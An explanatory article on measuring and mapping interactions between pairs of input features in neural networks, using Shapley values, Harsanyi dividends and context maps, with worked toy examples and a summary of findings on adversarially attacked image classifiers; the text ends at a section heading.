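# Visualising the context in which pairs of inputs interact in neural networks

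## What is an interaction between two inputs, and what is its context?

Two inputs of a neural network interact when their joint effect on the network's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, in a network that rates film reviews from negative to positive, the word "good" alone raises the rating and the word "not" alone hardly changes it, so the sum of their separate effects is positive. But together, as "not good", they lower the rating.

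How strongly two inputs interact often depends on what else the input contains. *Technical Note* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two eyes in a picture of a face, which interact because the rest of the face surrounds them and should not interact in this way without it. The other inputs present are the pair's *context*. Researchers have built several kinds of display to show which parts of the context matter, including the context map, a heat map for one chosen pair. These displays use a small amount of arithmetic, mostly from game theory.

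### One score per feature

People who want to explain a network's output usually start with *attribution*, which gives each input feature one score for its importance. An input feature is one unit of the input that an experimenter can keep or hide, such as an image patch, a word or a table column. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes more than twenty attribution methods as combinations of three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to condense the results into scores. The condensing step discards information about how features interact.

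The AND and OR functions each take two features, i and j, which are either present or absent. AND outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. OR outputs 1 when at least one is present and 0 otherwise. An attribution method should treat i and j alike, since they play the same part in each function. If it does, and it divides the full output of 1 between them when both are present, it gives each feature 1/2 for both AND and OR. It also gives each feature 1/2 for a plain sum in which each feature adds 1/2 regardless of the other.

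But removing j affects the three functions differently. The AND drops from 1 to 0, the OR stays at 1, and the sum falls to 1/2. No attribution method that satisfies those two conditions can show this difference, because it gives each feature only one number.

### Masking and the Shapley value

A trained network needs a value in every input position, so researchers *mask* a feature by overwriting it with a *baseline value* that stands for its absence. Let N be the set of all n features of an input, and let S be any subset of N. The masked output v(S) is the network's output when the features in S keep their real values and all others take their baseline values. So v(N) is the ordinary output, and v(∅) is the output when every feature takes its baseline value.

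Papers differ in the baseline value they use to replace a masked input. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses zero, so a masked word's usual vector becomes a vector of zeros. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses the feature's average value over many samples, so a masked image patch becomes a patch of average colour. Neither baseline truly removes the feature, and a badly chosen one can create effects that have little to do with the input. The output also has to be a single number, which for a classifier is typically the raw score of the correct category or the logarithm of the odds that the network assigns to it.

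With v(S) in hand, the best-known way to condense the masked outputs into one score per feature is the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the original setting v(S) is the payoff that a group of players can earn together, and the Shapley value is a fair share of the total for each player. For a network the players are features. Start from the fully masked input and restore the features one at a time in a random order. When the turn of feature i comes, note how much the output changes. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of that change over all possible orders:

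φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the AND, feature i adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages to φ(i) = 1/2. For the OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so φ(i) is again 1/2.

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only set of scores that meets four conditions, a uniqueness theorem that Gevaert and Saeys prove. Linearity requires that the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Dummy requires that a feature that contributes the same amount in all circumstances gets exactly that amount. Anonymity requires that renaming the features changes nothing. Efficiency requires that the scores add up to the whole output, or for a network to v(N) − v(∅). The theorem does not establish whether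 a set of single scores is what we want, and such scores plainly lose some information about the AND and the OR.

### The effect of a pair

What it loses takes four masked outputs to recover. The *pair effect* of i and j in a context S, where S contains neither of them, is

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

The pair effect is what j adds when i is present, v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}), minus what j adds when i is absent, v(S∪{j}) − v(S). Deng and colleagues give the example of a face recogniser. If the presence of the nose raises the importance of the mouth by 0.1, the interaction of nose and mouth is 0.1. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so the mouth also raises the importance of the nose by 0.1.

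With only two features the context is empty, and the three toy functions come apart at once:

| Function | Neither | i only | j only | Both | Shapley value of each | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) includes a common rule of thumb that a positive interaction roughly corresponds to AND-like behaviour and a negative one to OR-like behaviour. The rule has exceptions. Two features that each lower the output by 1, and that together also lower it by 1, are as redundant as the two halves of an OR, but their pair effect is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. The sign depends on how the joint effect compares with the sum of the separate ones, not on whether either feature helps. Zhang and colleagues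 describe negative interactions as "adversarial", which fits some cases but is misleading in others, because two copies of the same clue have a negative pair effect without working against each other.

Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds of a category, starting from log-odds of 0. Their pair effect in log-odds is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the pair effect is about −0.28 if v(S) is the probability. Two studies that measure v(S) on different scales can therefore disagree about which pairs interact, even if both calculate correctly.

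### What the context changes

Some pairs interact in the same way whatever surrounds them. Gevaert and Saeys work through a three-player game in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 5, players 2 and 3 earn 7, and all three earn 8. Player 1 adds 1 to any group. Players 2 and 3 interact, but their pair effect is 1 both without player 1 (7 − 2 − 4 + 0) and with player 1 (8 − 3 − 5 + 1), so there is nothing about context to display for this pair.

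Now take the *three-way AND*, the simplest function in which context does matter:

v(S) = 1 if i, j and k are all in S, otherwise 0

The features i and j interact only when k is present. Without k, the output is 0 whether or not i and j are present, so Δv(i,j,∅) = 0. With k, the output is the AND of i and j, so Δv(i,j,{k}) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

A real input has far more contexts than two. If n features are available, a pair has 2ⁿ⁻² of them, and for an image that an experimenter has divided into a grid of 16 by 16 patches that means 2²⁵⁴, a number with 77 digits. The usual summary is the *Shapley interaction index*. It averages the pair effect over all contexts of the same size, and then averages these averages over the sizes from 0 to n − 2:

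I(i,j) = 1/(n−1) · Σ over m = 0, …, n−2 of [ mean of Δv(i,j,S) over all S with |S| = m ]

The index gives every context size equal weight, although some sizes cover far more contexts than others. In the 256-patch image, the one empty context counts as much as all the contexts of 127 patches put together. Deng and colleagues also express the index as the Shapley value of i computed with j always present, minus the Shapley value of i computed with j always absent.

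In the three-way AND there is one context of size 0, with effect 0, and one of size 1, with effect 1. The index for (i,j) is therefore 1/2. Adding idle features does not change this. If the input has ten features and seven do nothing, k appears in a fraction m/8 of the contexts of size m, and the average of m/8 over m = 0 to 8 is again 1/2.

Many other functions also have an index of 1/2. In one, a different feature has the role of k. Another has no switch, and its output is 1/2 whenever i and j are both present, regardless of context. Someone who reads only the index cannot tell these functions apart, so they cannot identify k.

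An index of zero can mislead even more. Suppose the output is a majority vote, equal to 1 when at least two of i, j and k are present and 0 otherwise. Without k, the pair (i,j) behaves like an AND, with effect +1. With k, either i or j is enough, so the pair behaves like an OR, with effect 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. These effects average to an index of exactly 0. The same is true of the other pairs, so the index is 0 for every pair even though each interacts at full strength in every context.

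### Harsanyi dividends

To see where the dependence on context comes from, it helps to split the output into parts that belong to definite groups of features. The *Harsanyi dividend* w(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in S are present together. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the additional benefit from the collaboration of the features in S, over and above what they yield singly or in smaller groups. The formula subtracts those smaller contributions with alternating signs:

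w(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

For one feature this gives w({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅). For two it gives v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which is the pair effect in the empty context. For three it gives

w({i,j,k}) = v({i,j,k}) − v({i,j}) − v({i,k}) − v({j,k}) + v({i}) + v({j}) + v({k}) − v(∅)

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" together mean something like "calm down". A network that has learnt the phrase may give the three words a large dividend, and masking any one of them removes that contribution.

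Adding the dividends back together recovers every masked output:

v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of w(T)

In the game with payoffs 1, 2 and 4, the dividends of the single players are 1, 2 and 4, the dividend of players 2 and 3 together is 1, and the rest are 0, for a total of 8. In the three-way AND, the only nonzero dividend is w({i,j,k}) = 1.

Ren and colleagues prove that the dividends are the only quantities that recover all 2ⁿ masked outputs in this way, and they call the resulting explanation faithful. "Faithful" should be taken to mean only that the dividends account for the masked outputs, not that the network computes its answer from such groups. The proof uses no property of neural networks and would hold for any table of 2ⁿ numbers, including random ones. Their empirical finding is more informative. In the networks they examined, most dividends were close to zero, and for most networks between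 10 and 100 groups were enough to approximate the output.

The link to context now takes a few lines. Write each of the four outputs in the pair effect as a sum of dividends and ask how often a given group of features turns up:

- A group that contains neither i nor j occurs in all four outputs, with the signs +, −, − and +, and cancels.
- A group that contains i but not j occurs only in v(S∪{i,j}) and v(S∪{i}), with opposite signs, and cancels. The same goes for a group with j but not i.
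- A group that contains both i and j occurs only in v(S∪{i,j}), and stays.

What stays is

Δv(i,j,S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of w(T∪{i,j})

The pair effect in a context S is thus the pair's own dividend plus the dividends of every larger group formed by adding features from S to the pair. Ren and colleagues prove the same identity for groups of any size.

The term with T = ∅ is w({i,j}), which appears in every context. All other terms involve at least three features, so a pair effect can vary with the context only if the function contains an interaction of *order* three or more, where the order is the number of features that take part. Conversely, if some group of three or more features that contains i and j has a nonzero dividend, the pair effect does vary. When the context consists of the other members of a smallest such group, the pair effect differs from w({i,j}) by exactly that group's dividend.

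In the majority vote, for example, each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1 and the triple has a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2, so the effect of (i,j) is 1 without k and 1 − 2 = −1 with k.

With three features, the change that k makes to the effect of (i,j) is the three-way interaction w({i,j,k}). This is also the change that i makes to the effect of (j,k), and that j makes to the effect of (i,k), so we can choose any two of the features as the pair and treat the third as the context. A display of one pair's context therefore shows the higher-order interactions that include that pair.

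Dividends also explain what the averages do. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group, so each feature of the three-way AND gets 1/3. The Shapley interaction index does the same after merging i and j into one unit:

I(i,j) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖{i,j} of w(T∪{i,j}) / (|T|+1)

In the three-way AND, the merged unit shares the dividend with k and gets 1/2. The rest goes to k and does not appear in the number for the pair.

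### Where the ideas come from

Most of these tools are older than their use on neural networks. The dividends come from the economist John Harsanyi, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) credits his 1963 work with proving that they add up to the full output. Murofushi and Soneda proposed an interaction index for pairs in 1993, for decisions that weigh several criteria. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, then gave axioms for the interaction within a group of any size. Their indices extend the Shapley value and the related Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every context rather than to every context size.

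*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) traces the study of statistical interactions to the two-way analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s. This method tests whether the effects of two factors on an outcome simply add together. The paper extends the idea to any function. Two features interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of two parts, one without the first feature and one without the second. For a larger group, the sum has one part for each feature in the group, and each part leaves out its own feature. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), for example, features 1 and 2 interact, and so do features 2, 3 and 4 as a triple.

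On this statistical definition, a three-way interaction can exist only if all three of its pairs also interact. A pair counts as interacting if its effect is nonzero in any context, whereas the dividend w({i,j}) is the pair's effect in the empty context alone. In the three-way AND, the pair (i,j) has a dividend of zero, but i and j interact when k is present. A pair dividend of zero is therefore not evidence that the two features don't interact.

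## How is a map of the contexts that matter to a pair made?

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's effect over all contexts, so it cannot show which contexts matter. A context map uses the individual contexts instead, colouring each feature outside the pair according to its presence in the contexts that strengthen the pair's interaction. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. The paper describes it in a single paragraph and figure, and its other experiments are about language models.

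### From an image to an interaction score

Zhang and colleagues divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid and treat each of the 256 patches as a feature. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch is 14 by 14 pixels. The output is the raw score for the correct category, and the baseline value is zero. The user then picks two patches, i and j, for example one on each eye of a face. There are 32,640 possible pairs, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

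Next comes the pair's overall interaction, B. The idea is to join i and j into one unit that is always present or absent as a whole. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, illustrate this with the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" describe the person jointly and not word by word. B is the Shapley value of the joined unit minus the separate Shapley values of i and j:

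B = φ(i and j joined) − φ(i, with j masked) − φ(j, with i masked)

Masking the partner is essential. For example, if the function is an AND of features i and j, with nothing else in the input, the joined unit gets 1. If i and j received their ordinary Shapley values of 1/2 each, B would be 0, although the function is a pure interaction. With the partner masked, each gets 0 and B is 1.

B is in fact the Shapley interaction index in another form. Each of the three Shapley values belongs to a game with n − 1 players, namely the unit in question and the n − 2 features other than i and j. All three therefore average over the same contexts S with the same weights:

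P(S) = |S|! (n − 2 − |S|)! / (n − 1)!

In a given context S, the joined unit adds v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S), feature i adds v(S∪{i}) − v(S), and feature j adds v(S∪{j}) − v(S). Subtracting the contributions of i and j from that of the joined unit leaves the pair effect Δv(i,j,S), so

B = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i,j} of P(S) · Δv(i,j,S)

There are (n − 2)! / [m! (n − 2 − m)!] contexts of size m, so their weights add up to 1/(n − 1), as in the definition of the index. In the three-way AND, the joined unit and k form an ordinary AND, so the unit gets 1/2. Feature i gets 0 when j is masked, and j gets 0 when i is masked, so B is 1/2, as before.

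### Selecting and adding up the contexts

The map uses only the contexts that push in the same direction as B. A context S qualifies if

Δv(i,j,S) · B > 0

For a pair with a positive B, these are the contexts in which the pair effect is positive. For a pair with a negative B, they are the contexts in which it is negative. The method drops all the others. The value of patch k is then

M(k) = Σ of |Δv(i,j,S)| over the kept contexts S that contain k

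Suppose a kept context consists of 100 patches and the pair effect in it is 0.3. This context adds 0.3 to the value of each of those patches and nothing to the rest. The patches with the highest final totals are the hottest on the map.

Zhang and colleagues call the result a weighted average of contexts, but the formula is a sum. This makes little difference, since dividing every total by the same number only rescales the colours. The sum also leaves out the weights P(S), which matters more because each context size then counts in proportion to the number of contexts it has. More than 95% of contexts contain about half of the image, between 111 and 143 of the 254 available patches. Those sizes carry only 13% of the weight in B, so most of a pair's B can come from very small or very large contexts that contribute almost nothing to its map.

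Weighting every context equally is the Banzhaf convention. In their paper on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network, Zhang and colleagues compared the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of the interaction and found that their average strengths were closely related throughout training. This is some reassurance, but they averaged over many pairs of internal units, so the Shapley and Banzhaf maps of a single pair of patches could still differ.

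### What the calculation costs

An exact map for one pair in a grid of 256 patches requires running the network on all 2²⁵⁶ possible maskings of the grid, because there are 2²⁵⁴ contexts and each needs four masked outputs. At a billion runs per second, this would take more than 10⁶⁰ years.

In practice, researchers estimate B by sampling. They can draw a context size at random, then a random context of that size, and average the pair effects across the sampled contexts. Equivalently, they can draw a probability p uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep each of the other features with probability p. The probability of drawing a particular context S is then the integral of p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−2−|S|) over p from 0 to 1, which equals P(S).

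The samples are small. Zhang and colleagues used 100 samples per pair, or about 400 network runs, to draw the pictures of interaction strength for the dropout paper. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, measured average interactions with 200 pairs per image and 100 contexts for each pair and context size, which takes 80,000 runs for one image at one size. With only 100 of the 2²⁵⁴ possible contexts sampled, some of the pattern on any map will be due to chance.

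The sampling method also affects which map is produced. If the user draws the context size first, large and small contexts appear as often as medium ones, and the sum over the sample estimates a map with Shapley weights. If the user instead tosses a fair coin to decide whether to include each patch, the sum estimates the formula as written. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* does not specify which method or how many contexts it used for its maps.

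### What the published maps show

The original figure illustrates a definition by showing the "salient contexts" of several pairs. It is not evidence that the maps work, because Zhang and colleagues do not name the network or the images, describe what the maps show, or report any test of them.

Ren and colleagues study why small, deliberate changes to an image can mislead a network. They apply the same formula to contexts of one fixed size at a time. Their maps come from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two widely used image classifiers, and cover pairs whose interaction strength is in the top 10%. Red boxes mark the pair. Patches that appear frequently in contexts that cause significant interactions are red, and those that appear infrequently are blue. In a picture of a peacock, they associate the interactions in small contexts with the bird's body and the green garden around it.

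This interpretation is based on looking at a few examples. The body and the garden probably cover most of the photograph, so it is hard to say what map would have contradicted the description. Ren and colleagues also don't test the formula on a function whose correct map is known in advance.

A map of interaction strength is easy to confuse with a context map, but it shows only where interactions occur, not their contexts. For the dropout paper, Zhang and colleagues made such a map by colouring each patch by the average strength of its interactions with neighbouring patches. In photographs of celebrities, patches on the face usually interacted more strongly with their neighbours than patches in the background did.

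### A test with a known answer

We can check a map on the three-way AND by adding a fourth feature l that never affects the output. Since i and j interact exactly when k is present, a good map of their context should highlight k and leave l blank.

| Context S | Pair effect | Kept? | Shapley weight P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | no | 1/3 |
| {k} | 1 | yes | 1/6 |
| {l} | 0 | no | 1/6 |
| {k,l} | 1 | yes | 1/3 |

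B is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, so the method keeps the two contexts with a positive effect. Both contain k, so M(k) = 1 + 1 = 2. One also contains l, so M(l) = 1. If we multiply each effect by its Shapley weight, k gets 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 and l gets 1/3.

The irrelevant feature l thus receives half of k's value, or two thirds with Shapley weights, only because it is often present when k is. The formula assigns value to features for being present in the right contexts, even if they have nothing to do with the effect.

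Adding more irrelevant features does not change these ratios. Each of the 253 irrelevant patches in a 256-patch image still gets half of k's value without weights and two thirds of it with weights. The neutral level of a context map is therefore well above zero, and a reader who compares patches with zero will wrongly conclude that the whole image matters.

The ranking is correct in this example, and k would stand out if the colour scale ran from the lowest patch to the highest. But the difference between relevant and irrelevant features can be very small. Suppose that i and j interact only when ten particular features are all present. With Shapley weights, each of the ten gets 1/11 and each irrelevant feature gets 1/12, a difference of 9%. (Without weights, each of the ten still gets twice as much as an irrelevant feature.) If any one of five features is enough for i and j to interact, each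 of the five gets only 3% more than an irrelevant feature on the unweighted map, because most contexts that lack one of the five contain at least one of the other four.

Two more cases are easy to misread. If the pair effect is the same in every context, all patches have the same exact value, and any differences on a sampled map are due to chance. A colour scale that stretches from the lowest value to the highest would show that noise as strong contrasts in colour. If the pair effect is 1 without k and 1/2 with it, then M(k) = 1 and M(l) = 3/2. Here k has a positive value even though it weakens the interaction, and the weakening is visible only when k is compared with l.

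### Comparing contexts with and without a feature

A *contrast map* removes the neutral level by subtraction. For each feature k, it shows

C(k) = mean of Δv(i,j,S) over contexts with k − mean of Δv(i,j,S) over contexts without k

The contrast map uses all contexts, with equal weight, and keeps the signs of their effects. In the example, the pair effect depends only on k. It is always 1 with k and 0 without it, so C(k) = 1. With or without l, the effects are 0 and 1, which average 1/2, so C(l) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

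The two maps are closely related. Let W be the sum of |Δv(i,j,S)| over all kept contexts. If no context has an effect opposite in sign to B, then

C(k) = [2M(k) − W] / 2ⁿ⁻³, with a minus sign in front if B is negative

In the example, W and 2ⁿ⁻³ are both 2, which gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 for k and (2 − 2)/2 = 0 for l. The neutral level of the original map is therefore W/2, and publishing W next to an unweighted map would let readers see which patches lie above this level.

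A contrast map needs no extra network runs if a coin toss decides whether each patch is present. Every patch is then in about half of the sampled contexts, so the same sample can be used for all 254 comparisons. If contexts are sampled by size, however, the irrelevant feature l again appears to matter, because contexts with l are larger on average than contexts without it, and larger contexts are more likely to contain k. In the four-feature example, the mean effect is 2/3 with l and 1/3 without it, so l gets a contrast of 1/3. Shapley weights therefore require comparing each context with the same context plus the feature, which takes additional runs for every patch.

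The contrast is the average three-way interaction of i, j and k, so the value at k on the map for (i,j) equals the value at j on the map for (i,k).

Harsanyi dividends also separate k from l. In the three-way AND, w({i,j,k}) is 1 and w({i,j,k,l}) is 0, so l gets no credit. But computing the dividend for a pair and t other features requires the pair effects in all 2ᵗ subsets of those features, so the method is infeasible for contexts of 100 patches.

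### When a pair's effects cancel

Contexts with opposite effects cause a more serious problem than irrelevant features do. Suppose the output is 0 unless i and j are both present. When both are present, the output is +1 with k and −1 without it. Feature l is again irrelevant. The pair effect is then +1 in the contexts {k} and {k,l}, and −1 in the contexts ∅ and {l}.

These effects average to B = 0, so the product Δv(i,j,S) · B is 0 in every context. No context passes the test and the map is blank, even though k alone determines the direction in which the pair interacts. The contrast map shows this, with C(k) = 1 − (−1) = 2 and C(l) = 0.

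In a real network, B will rarely be exactly zero. Values close to zero are more likely and arguably worse, because the map then depends on the sign of B. The table shows what happens when the effect with k changes slightly and the effect without k stays at −1.

| Effect with k | B | M(k) | M(l) | C(k) | C(l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.05 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | blank | blank | 2.0 | 0 |
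| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |

On the original map, k goes from the hottest feature to the coldest, although the function has barely changed. When B is computed from a sample of contexts, chance alone can cause this reversal, so two researchers could publish opposite maps of the same pair.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a different kind of cancellation, in which a set of three or more features has positive interactions in some subgroups that offset negative ones in others. In their example of four features, i and j interact positively, as do k and l, while all other interactions are negative. They therefore find the groupings of the set that give the highest and lowest total Shapley values, and use the difference between these totals as their measure. A pair can only be grouped together or split, so for a pair this measure is |B|. If B is 0 because contexts cancel, the measure is 0 too.

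Ren and colleagues introduced a ratio that comes closer to what is needed. For contexts of a given size, they divide the absolute value of the average pair effect by the average of the effects' absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. They found higher ratios in networks trained to resist deliberately altered images than in standard networks, especially for small contexts.

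The ratio only measures whether the signs agree, so Ren and colleagues seem to go too far when they take a high ratio to indicate that the interactions are specific to one category of image. A pair whose effect depends on k would lower the ratio even if every feature involved belonged to the same category.

The ratio would still be useful, though, as a warning of how much a map leaves out. If the ratio is r when all contexts are weighted equally, and the average effect has the same sign as B, then the method drops contexts that hold (1 − r)/2 of the total absolute effect. For example, at a ratio of 0.2, the map leaves out 40% of that total.

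Ren and colleagues chose pairs by the strength of their average interaction. This method also tends to leave out of the figures pairs whose effects largely cancel, even though context may matter most for them.

### Reading a map

On an exact, unweighted context map, a feature that never changes the pair effect has a value of W/2. So if a patch's value differs from W/2 by more than sampling error can explain, or if its contrast is nonzero, the patch affects how i and j interact in at least some contexts. This is a finding about the network, but only for one pair in one image, with one category score and one baseline value.

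A feature with a contrast of 0 can still affect how a pair interacts. Suppose i and j interact only when exactly one of k and m is present. The mean pair effect is 1/2 whether or not k is present, so k has a contrast of 0, and so does m. The original map doesn't distinguish k and m from irrelevant features either, because it gives them all the same value. A patch at the neutral level may therefore be irrelevant, or its influence may cancel across contexts, just as the pair's own effect can.

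Nor can a map of either kind show how features of the context work together. A contrast map is really an attribution, with the pair effect in the place of the network's output, and it has the same weakness as any set of single scores. Suppose that i and j interact

- only when k and m are both present, or
- when at least one of them is present, or
- at half strength for each of them that is present.

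In all three cases the contrast map gives 1/2 to k, 1/2 to m and 0 to every other patch. To tell the cases apart, the user can measure the pair effect with neither k nor m, with k alone, with m alone and with both. If the rest of the context stays fixed, this takes only 16 runs of the network.

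## What changes between small and large contexts?

Contexts differ in size as well as in content, and size is much the easier of the two to study. Two image patches may hardly interact when three other patches are visible and interact strongly when 250 are. In their paper on dropout, Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the pair effect separately for each context size m:

I^(m)(i,j) = mean of Δv(i,j,S) over all S ⊆ N∖{i,j} with |S| = m

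For an input with n features, the context of a pair ranges in size from 0, where every other feature is masked, to n − 2, where none is. The Shapley interaction index is the unweighted average of the pair's mean interactions at these n − 1 sizes.

If we add idle features to the three-way AND, a fraction m/(n − 2) of the contexts of size m contain k. So I^(m)(i,j) = m/(n − 2), which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as m grows. For the majority vote it is 1 − 2m/(n − 2), which falls from +1 through 0 to −1. The index of that pair is 0 because the positive averages for small contexts cancel the negative averages for large ones.

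### A large context is not a large group

Harsanyi dividends make it clear what each average contains. A group made up of i, j and t other features adds its dividend to the pair effect only in contexts that contain all t of them. Among contexts of size m, this happens in a fraction

[m(m − 1) … (m − t + 1)] / [(n − 2)(n − 3) … (n − 1 − t)]

which is roughly (m/(n − 2))ᵗ. When half the other features are present, a group with one extra feature counts for about 1/2 of its dividend, and a group with ten extra features for about 1/1000.

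At m = 0, I^(m) is the pair's own dividend. At m = n − 2, it is the sum of the dividends of all groups that contain i and j, including the pair itself. A strong interaction in a large context may therefore involve very few features. In the three-way AND, the pair's interaction reaches full strength in the largest context, although k is the only feature in that context that matters. If a pair's effect doesn't depend on context, I^(m) is the same for every m.

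How I^(m) changes with m reveals large groups of interacting features. A steady climb suggests groups with one feature besides the pair, while a curve that stays flat and then rises sharply near the end suggests groups with many. Ren and colleagues describe interactions at large m as complex collaborations over large contexts, but the definition of I^(m) doesn't support that reading on its own.

### Splitting the output by context size

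These averages also add up to the network's output. Ren and colleagues prove that

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ over i of [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ over i ≠ j, Σ over m = 0, …, n−2 of [(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))] · I^(m)(i,j)

where the sum counts each pair twice, as (i,j) and as (j,i). To see where the weights come from, restore the features one at a time in a random order. The first feature adds what it adds alone. With every further feature j that is already in place, the expected gain from feature i changes by the average interaction of i and j at that context size. An interaction at size m therefore affects the gains at all later positions in the order, and there are n − 1 − m of those.

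The three-way AND with no idle features has six ordered pairs, each with I^(0) = 0 and I^(1) = 1. The weight at m = 1 is 1/6, so the sum is 1, as expected. In a 256-patch image, an interaction in the empty context has 255 times the weight of an equally strong one in the full context. A plot of I^(m) against m therefore exaggerates how much the largest contexts contribute to the output.

This identity holds for any function, as does the recovery of masked outputs from dividends, so it can't be evidence that the network processes inputs in pairs.

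### Are the maps local at small sizes and global at large ones?

Ren and colleagues concluded from their maps of single context sizes that small contexts usually represent simple features of local collaborations and that large contexts usually reflect complex, global ones. They say that *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (Cheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that small contexts mainly reflect simple and common concepts, while large contexts mainly reflect complex and global ones.

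Much of the visible difference between the maps for small and large contexts would appear whatever the network did. Suppose that i and j interact only when patch k is present, and let l be any irrelevant patch. Among the contexts of size m that contain k, a fraction (m − 1)/253 also contain l. The value of l on the map is therefore that fraction of k's value, which grows with m.

| Context size m | Share of the image | Value of an irrelevant patch, relative to k |
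|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5% | 5% |
| 127 | 50% | 50% |
| 243 | 95% | 96% |

The map shows one bright patch on a dark background at m = 13, but is bright almost everywhere at m = 243. The interaction is the same and depends on one patch in both cases, although a reader would call it local from the first map and global from the second.

Sampling makes the large-context map worse. Of 100 random contexts of 243 patches each, about 96 contain k, and three or four of the 253 irrelevant patches will by chance be in all 96. Those patches then tie with k for the hottest on the map.

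Comparing contexts with and without a patch works better here too. At a fixed size, the mean effect with k minus the mean effect without it is 1, while for an irrelevant patch the difference is only −1/253. But only 4% of contexts of 243 patches lack k, so a sample of 100 would contain about four of them. A usable contrast map for large contexts therefore needs either far more samples or contexts that the experimenter builds in matched pairs.

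The word "local" is also misleading for small contexts. A context of 13 random patches is scattered across the whole image, and its patches are no closer to i and j than those of a large context. Varying m changes only the number of patches, so it can't show whether a pair depends on its neighbours or on distant parts of the image. One could test this by keeping the size fixed and comparing contexts near the pair with contexts far away.

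### How attacks on images change the interactions

The maps are a small part of Ren and colleagues' paper, which is mainly about adversarial images and adversarial training. Adversarial images are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Adversarial training uses such images to make networks more resistant to them.

Ren and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of six image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested PointNet++, a network for three-dimensional shapes. The attack changes an image in many small steps, altering each pixel's brightness by at most 32 of the 255 levels. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the attacks so that each lowered the raw score of the correct category by about 8. The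 output v(S) was the log probability of that category.

In the standard ResNet-18, the attack hardly changed the average interaction in contexts smaller than half the image, but at m = 0.95n (243 patches) the average fell from 0.01 to −0.059. Large contexts also changed most when masked patches were set to zero instead of average values, and when the network was a ResNet-50 trained by randomised smoothing, a different defence. When v(S) was the score of the wrong category that the attack promoted, interactions in large contexts rose instead. Increasing the attack from 4 to 32 steps raised the change at 0.95n from 0.23 to 0.61, and the change at 0.7n from 0.05 to 0.15.

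The weights in the decomposition somewhat alter how the total change is distributed across context sizes. Ren and colleagues report the share that fell on each of eleven context sizes in ResNet-18. The table gives the shares for five of those sizes, before and after multiplying each change by its weight in the output.

| Context size | Standard | Standard, weighted | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, weighted |
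|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 2% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 7% | 9.5% | 16% |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 13% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 15% | 14.4% | 5% |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 12% | 16.0% | 3% |

In the standard network, the steep rise towards 0.95n disappears, and contexts of 0.7n and above contribute about equally to the damage. In the adversarially trained network, contexts of about half the image contribute most. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' weighted curves, where small and medium contexts account for more of the damage after adversarial training.

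### What an average over all pairs can show

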